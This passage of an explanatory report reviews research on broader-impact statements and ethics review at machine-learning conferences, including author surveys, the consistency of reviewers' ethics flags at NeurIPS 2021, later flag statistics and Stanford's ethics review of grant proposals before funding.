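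In 72 statements, the authors indicated who should act. They named practitioners, companies, policymakers and other researchers, and occasionally took on a task themselves, such as joining policy discussions about their technology. In another 22, they made recommendations without indicating who should carry them out.

Liu and colleagues examined responsibility more closely in a random sample of 231 discussions from 2021. NeurIPS's ethics guidelines had asked authors how they might mitigate the harms they identified. Authors proposed a mitigation in only 26 discussions (11%) and described one they had carried out in five (2.2%). One proposal was simply that people ensure the method "cannot be used for any purpose that may have negative social impacts".

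Even the 2.2% may overstate what authors did to mitigate harm. In one of the five cases, they worried about the environmental impact of training large models and offered their own faster algorithm as the mitigation. The algorithm does reduce that impact, but it looks like something they would have published anyway. But some of the 231 discussions came from authors who saw no harm to mitigate, so a figure near 100% would be unrealistic. The drop from 62 in 300 to 26 in 231 also does not show that authors became less helpful, because the 2020 count included general advice such as checking a model's assumptions before using it.

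Many authors attributed harm to causes outside their own work. In 14% of the discussions they blamed malicious users, and in 18% they warned about using the method for the wrong task or in the wrong conditions. Others left the problem to practitioners or future research, or argued that their paper shared the risks of its subfield and added no new ones. One paper on clustering, for instance, acknowledged that clustering in general raises questions of fairness and privacy but said the work was not expected to make them worse.

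Liu and colleagues regard writing about factors beyond anyone's control as a way of avoiding responsibility, and they worry that authors who do it may feel less responsible than before. The statement in the clustering paper was probably right about that paper, since one more algorithm rarely changes much. But everyone in the subfield can make the same argument, and if they all do, no paper will deal with the problem.

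### Boilerplate

Neither of the 2020 studies counted how often authors reused the same sentences, which would be the most direct measure of boilerplate. The nearest substitute is the 10% opt-out rate, which covers authors who copied the sentence NeurIPS had supplied but leaves out generic paragraphs about privacy and bias. Liu and colleagues noticed that authors in 2021 kept citing the same few misuses, mainly deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. Applying the 2018 proposal's media-coverage test would have turned up the same harms.

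In language technology, Karamolegkou and colleagues found that most ethics statements consisted of disclaimers. Authors wrote that their work raised no concerns, that they had paid their annotators fairly or that they followed the field's code of ethics. Over a third of the statements identified no ethical issue. At NIME, many statements were a single paragraph that followed the wording of the conference's instructions.

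ICML provides standard wording for authors to declare that no consequence needs highlighting. Because the wording is fixed, its use should be easy to count, but nobody seems to have published a count. The impact statement still has a definite use in some cases. In its 2026 guidance, ICML tells authors who use datasets containing copyrighted material to address this in the statement.

Nobody appears to have studied impact statements written with language models either. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a test at NeurIPS 2024 of a language model as an assistant for the paper checklist, which by then asked about both positive and negative impacts. But helping authors with a checklist is different from drafting the discussion. A chatbot can now produce 169 fluent words on privacy and fairness in a few seconds, so the length of a statement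 is much weaker evidence of effort than it was in 2020.

Jessica Hullman, who worked on both the 2020 and 2021 analyses, described many of the statements as "fairly vacuous". Against this background, she suggested in 2024 that authors cite existing critical work when they discuss impacts. She argued that critics have less reason than authors to say little about harms, and that researchers often write the related-work section early, when they might still change their plans. She also saw a contradiction in the existing rules, which assume both that social consequences take careful thought and that people who have never considered them can describe them well.

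The commenter who predicted "citation manufacturing" expected something worse than padding, with researchers rushing to publish the standard critical paper on each popular method so that later authors would cite it by default. The commenter said this already happens in deep learning, where authors keep citing weak critiques from around 2020 and ignore better recent ones. Hullman replied that researchers doing low-risk work could presumably still decline to discuss impacts, which would limit the number of forced citations. She also thought researchers could test her idea by comparing statements written as part of related work with stand-alone ones, to see which were better and which authors found easier to write.

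## How authors and ethics reviewers behaved: surveys and review records

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), who worked at the Montreal company Element AI, circulated an anonymous questionnaire on Slack, mailing lists and social media. They wanted to find out how long authors spent on their statements and whether reviewers read them, which nobody can tell from the published text. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* reports the answers.

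Fifty people responded, and 37 of them (74%) had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. The great majority of these authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and 31 of the 37 wrote it without help from anyone outside the team. More than three-quarters believed that reviewers had ignored the statements. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would decide whether a statement was adequate, yet 43% were confident that their own was adequate.

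When asked what would have helped most, 92% wanted examples. It is unclear whether this is a share of the 37 authors or of all 50 respondents, and the figure fits either (34 of 37 or 46 of 50). Of the respondents, 56% thought "broader impact" was the wrong way to frame the requirement. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels."

The 50 respondents were volunteers, and the conference had more than 9,000 submissions, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The low effort they reported is believable, since most people can write 169 words in two hours. Their belief that reviewers ignored the statements is less reliable, because authors saw only their own reviews, and the program chairs did make a few authors rewrite the section.

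Computer scientists seem to consider the consequences of their work mainly when someone requires it. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 researchers at ten North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 thought researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. Ten said they spent too little time on it, and four said they spent none. The recruiting email mentioned the aim of helping researchers anticipate consequences, so those who agreed to talk probably cared more about the issue than most.

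Several participants thought their good intentions made harm unlikely, or that their work was too far from use to matter. Others mistakenly relied on institutional review boards (IRBs), the university committees that protect people who take part in experiments. Under US rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. One participant had worked on a computer-vision project that made spying easier for the National Security Agency, and accepted this because "that is kind of why they were funding us."

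The participants had a low opinion of impact statements. One called them a bandage on a deeper wound, and another said they make people think about society while writing a paper rather than while designing a study. But the participants also said they anticipated consequences only when writing grant applications, IRB applications and ethics statements, which is a better argument for a requirement than any they offered.

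Thirteen people described how an unintended consequence had affected their later decisions, and three of them had ended a project or dropped an idea. One changed research topics after reading Reddit comments on a video of the work. Some people did choose different projects, as Hecht had hoped, but because of bad experiences rather than disclosure.

### From a flag to a decision

Ethics review at NeurIPS usually starts with a technical reviewer. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reproduces the 2021 review form, which, like the 2020 form, had separate questions about ethics and about the authors' discussion of impacts. A reviewer who asked for an ethics review could name the expertise needed, such as privacy or legal compliance.

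An algorithm then assigned the paper to two ethics reviewers from a pool of 105, many of them from outside machine learning. They commented on the paper and discussed it with the technical reviewers, and the authors could reply. In most cases the area chair weighed the ethics reviewers' advice alongside other considerations. Serious cases went to the ethics review chairs and program chairs, who could accept the paper, accept it on condition that the authors made certain changes, or reject it.

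The 2020 process was much smaller. Only papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics review, where 22 reviewers assessed 13 papers. The program chairs rejected four of these and accepted seven on conditions, such as thoroughly revising the impact section or removing a problematic dataset.

Liu and colleagues were wrong to rule out purely ethical rejections in 2020. In their report, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), the chairs gave "ethical considerations" as the reason for rejecting the four papers, which had impressed the technical reviewers. Lance Fortnow, who wrote the blog post, could not tell what criteria the chairs had used. He thought there were legitimate reasons to reject a paper, such as a breach of professional ethics, but saw "a fine line" between those and disliking its results.

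In 2021 the organisers sent every flagged paper to ethics review, however poor its technical prospects, because they wanted the process to educate authors. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), who ran it, reported in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (2.9%). The chairs accepted eight papers conditionally, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one because they thought its authors could not make the necessary changes before the final version was due. NeurIPS rejected fewer papers over ethics than in 2020, although it sent about twenty times as many to ethics review.

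### Whether two committees flagged the same papers

A separate experiment on the consistency of acceptance decisions also showed how consistently reviewers raised ethics flags. The organisers sent 882 of the 2021 NeurIPS submissions to two committees that worked independently. Reviewers flagged 23 of the original copies and 22 of the duplicates, but only three papers were flagged by both committees.

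If reviewers had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap between the two committees would have been 23 × 22 ÷ 882, or about 0.6 papers. An overlap of three or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the flags carried some information. A paper flagged by one committee was roughly five times as likely as an average paper to be flagged by the other. Still, each committee flagged only about 13% of the papers that the other had flagged. An overlap of three is too small for precise estimates, but the agreement was clearly poor.

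Individual reviewers also disagreed. Of the conference's flagged papers, 97% had a flag from only one reviewer, and just eight had flags from more than one.

A paper that only one committee flagged did not necessarily have a problem. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both ethics reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35%, both found one in 39%, and they disagreed about the remaining 26%. If they had tossed coins, they would have disagreed about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is roughly 0.5 for the ethics reviewers and roughly 0.1 for the two committees' flags. The ethics reviewers were moderately consistent in judging papers, but the committees were less consistent in choosing which papers to flag for them.

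Technical reviewers also failed to flag papers that the chairs thought were obvious candidates for ethics review. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for certain keywords and found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. Other unflagged papers used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Some reviewers, however, flagged papers simply because the authors had presented the results badly.

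The 2018 proposers foresaw uneven enforcement, and a common rule had not eliminated it. The small number of rejections is therefore poor evidence that the other papers were harmless.

### Flags since 2021

Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), that year's ethics chairs, wrote in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that 115 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track had no category of concern. The chairs checked all 115 by hand and saw no apparent issue in 103.

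The separate track for datasets and benchmarks had more serious cases for its size. Of 81 flagged papers, 31 had confirmed issues, and the chairs considered four of these severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. Consent, privacy and web scraping came up often. Datasets are easier to assess than distant social effects, because an ethics reviewer can ask how the authors collected the data.

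In 2023 the NeurIPS organisers required main-track reviewers to name at least one area of concern. According to NeurIPS (2023), reviewers across both tracks flagged 502 of 13,321 papers (3.77%), down from 4.37% a year earlier. The chairs who reported these figures counted 474 flagged papers in 2022, whereas Luccioni and colleagues had counted 500.

| Year | Main-track submissions | Ethics review | Accepted on conditions | Rejected over ethics |
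|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 reviewed | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 flagged (2.9%) | 8 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 or 419 flagged (3.5% or 4.0%) | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 flagged (3.2%) | Not reported | Not reported |

The 2023 chairs took the lower rate, and especially the fall from 25% to 11% in the datasets track, as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. It could equally mean that reviewers were flagging papers more carefully in the main track, or noticing fewer problems as the conference grew. The two committees agreed so little in 2021 that a change of half a percentage point is very weak evidence about the papers.

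The chairs also reported that the share of flagged papers with concerns about discrimination and bias rose from 13.0% in 2022 to 33.7% in 2023. They seem to have divided the 2023 count by the 2022 total. Dividing by the 2023 total gives 31%, which is still a large rise. Part of that rise probably came from requiring reviewers to choose a category.

Language-technology conferences have tried having chairs screen flagged papers before full ethics review. At ACL 2024, reviewers flagged 391 papers and the ethics chairs picked out 75 for full review, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). The committee reached 56 decisions. It found no issue in one paper, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27, and recommended rejecting four. This seems a much better use of ethics reviewers than in 2021, when pairs of them often found nothing wrong. But screening doesn't catch problematic papers that no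 reviewer flags.

The 2023 figures appear to be the latest NeurIPS has published. The program chairs' account of 2025 covers submissions, reviewers and acceptance rates but not ethics review. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as advisory and reserves rejection for rare, gross violations of its code of ethics. At ICLR, the conference that Nishi and colleagues studied, the number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

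### What ethics reviewers asked for

Ethics reviewers mostly asked authors to write more. Liu and colleagues read the 96 public reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. Two-thirds recommended adding something, usually further discussion or documentation, and only 6.3% recommended removing anything. About half asked authors to identify or discuss an ethical issue, while 27.1% asked for steps towards mitigation. Some of these asked only for a fuller discussion of possible safeguards. One reviewer wrote that the authors did not have to "fix" the problems but should be able to explain how they affected the value of the model.

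A few requests went further. One reviewer asked a team to remove experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. Another recommended against using 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset its creators had withdrawn. The authors agreed to replace it and said they had used it because an earlier paper had.

Some ethics reviewers excused papers by arguing, as authors often did, that the problem belonged to the whole subfield. One reviewer thought possible misuse of an image-generation method was no reason to reject the paper, since the risk was hardly unique to that method. This reasoning is fair to the authors, who would otherwise be penalized for everyone's choices.

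In all 56 responses that Liu and colleagues examined, authors showed some willingness to adopt suggestions. But the reviews of 215 rejected papers were not public, and those papers' authors seem to have replied less often. Authors answered 58% of the public reviews, compared with 31% of all the ethics reviews that Bengio and colleagues counted. Presumably, many authors with weak papers had already given up.

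Authors could also promise a reviewer changes without making them, because the chairs checked for the changes only when acceptance depended on them. At ICLR, Nishi and colleagues read 25 complete review histories and found that authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version after a rejection. Usually only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical matters.

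Authors left the methods and procedures unchanged in 370 resubmissions, of which 217 had no visible change related to the concern and 153 mainly had new wording. In the other 76, authors changed the methods or procedures, for instance by removing identifying details or adding safety evaluations. The sample leaves out abandoned projects, where a flag may have had its strongest effects. The sample is also not enough to show that the flag caused the changes in the 76 resubmissions.

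Nishi and colleagues invited the 25 papers' authors to explain themselves, and three agreed. One called peer review "really about an editorial process" and another compared it to a coin flip. These remarks fit the papers, though three people cannot represent a field. The researchers recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, so that concerns are not lost after a rejection. They also want conferences to review ethics before authors have finished the work.

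The program chairs of NAACL, a language-technology conference, had reached a similar view in 2021 after conditionally accepting seven papers and then rejecting one of them. Their *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* called ethics review highly valuable but very difficult to do well in its current form. They wanted as much of it as possible to happen before submission.

### Stanford's review before funding

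Stanford University tried this with grants. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) designed the scheme and evaluated its first year in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Applicants for grants from a large AI institute at the university had to submit a short statement with each proposal. They had to describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, give principles for reducing those risks, and explain how the research design would follow those principles. The designers had added the part about reducing risks after early applicants named risks only to argue that they were unlikely.

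The institute first chose, on merit, the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each one, one from the proposal's broad field and another from a complementary discipline. They rated their concern from 1 to 5 and met to discuss the hardest cases. Every applicant received comments, and some had to respond before the panel would recommend releasing the money. The institute kept the final decision.

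The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. On 26 of the small grants, panellists raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned. Catching such omissions is probably the scheme's main advantage over a form. The British nanoscience applicants also had to consider risks early, but they lacked guidance.

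One large grant, for AI tutoring systems, closely resembled the home-care example in the 2018 proposal. The panel asked whether the systems would displace teachers. The team cited research suggesting that teachers' jobs were among the least at risk, and committed to designing the systems for classrooms with a teacher present. It also agreed to test them with diverse groups of students, since software designed to keep students enrolled might underserve those most likely to drop out.

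Other commitments were weaker. A team developing a sensor to detect stress at work had to explain what would stop oppressive employers from using it for surveillance. The team promised to describe the sensor's privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although an employer could ignore the papers.

Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% thought the ethics review had influenced their project's design, including four of the six who had to respond to the panel. All the respondents were willing to go through it again, some only if required. They had just received grants from the scheme they were judging, and a few had applied partly because of the ethics review. Bernstein and colleagues also had no measure of the respondents' attitudes beforehand. The answers are good evidence that researchers will tolerate such a review, but weaker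 evidence that it improves their work.

### Whether earlier review solves the problem

The interviews give a better idea of what changed. Of 16 grant recipients, four named concrete changes to their research. One team considered making privacy its leading research question, with buildings as one application, a change no author could make a week before a conference deadline. Six others expected the review to affect their projects but were too early in the work to say how, and five reported no change. The last thought the panel's advice could have helped but came too late, because it concerned data the team had already collected.

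A quarter of the Stanford interviewees named a change, which is not obviously better than the 17% of ICLR resubmissions with changes to methods or procedures. The figures are hard to compare because the Stanford researchers were describing their own plans, and many had low-risk projects that needed no change. Earlier review clearly allows larger changes, but nobody has compared similar projects with and without earlier review.

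One engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of "bad ways of using this technology" because they did not want to embarrass themselves in front of the Stanford panel. NeurIPS authors spent about that long or less on their statements, but most had already finished the research and expected nobody to read them. Timing and expecting a reader may both matter, but the Stanford evidence cannot separate their effects.

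Reviewing proposals also has a drawback, because researchers know less at that stage about what they will build. Bernstein and colleagues planned to check each project again in its annual report to the funder, which would help if plans changed. Weighing benefits against harms was no easier at the proposal stage. A medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped the team decide whether "the positives outweigh the negatives", the judgment that grant reviewers were supposed to make under the 2018 proposal.

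The Stanford panel had influence because researchers needed the money. A company that pays for its own research has no reason to apply, so a conference may be the first place where anyone outside the company can ask about the harms.
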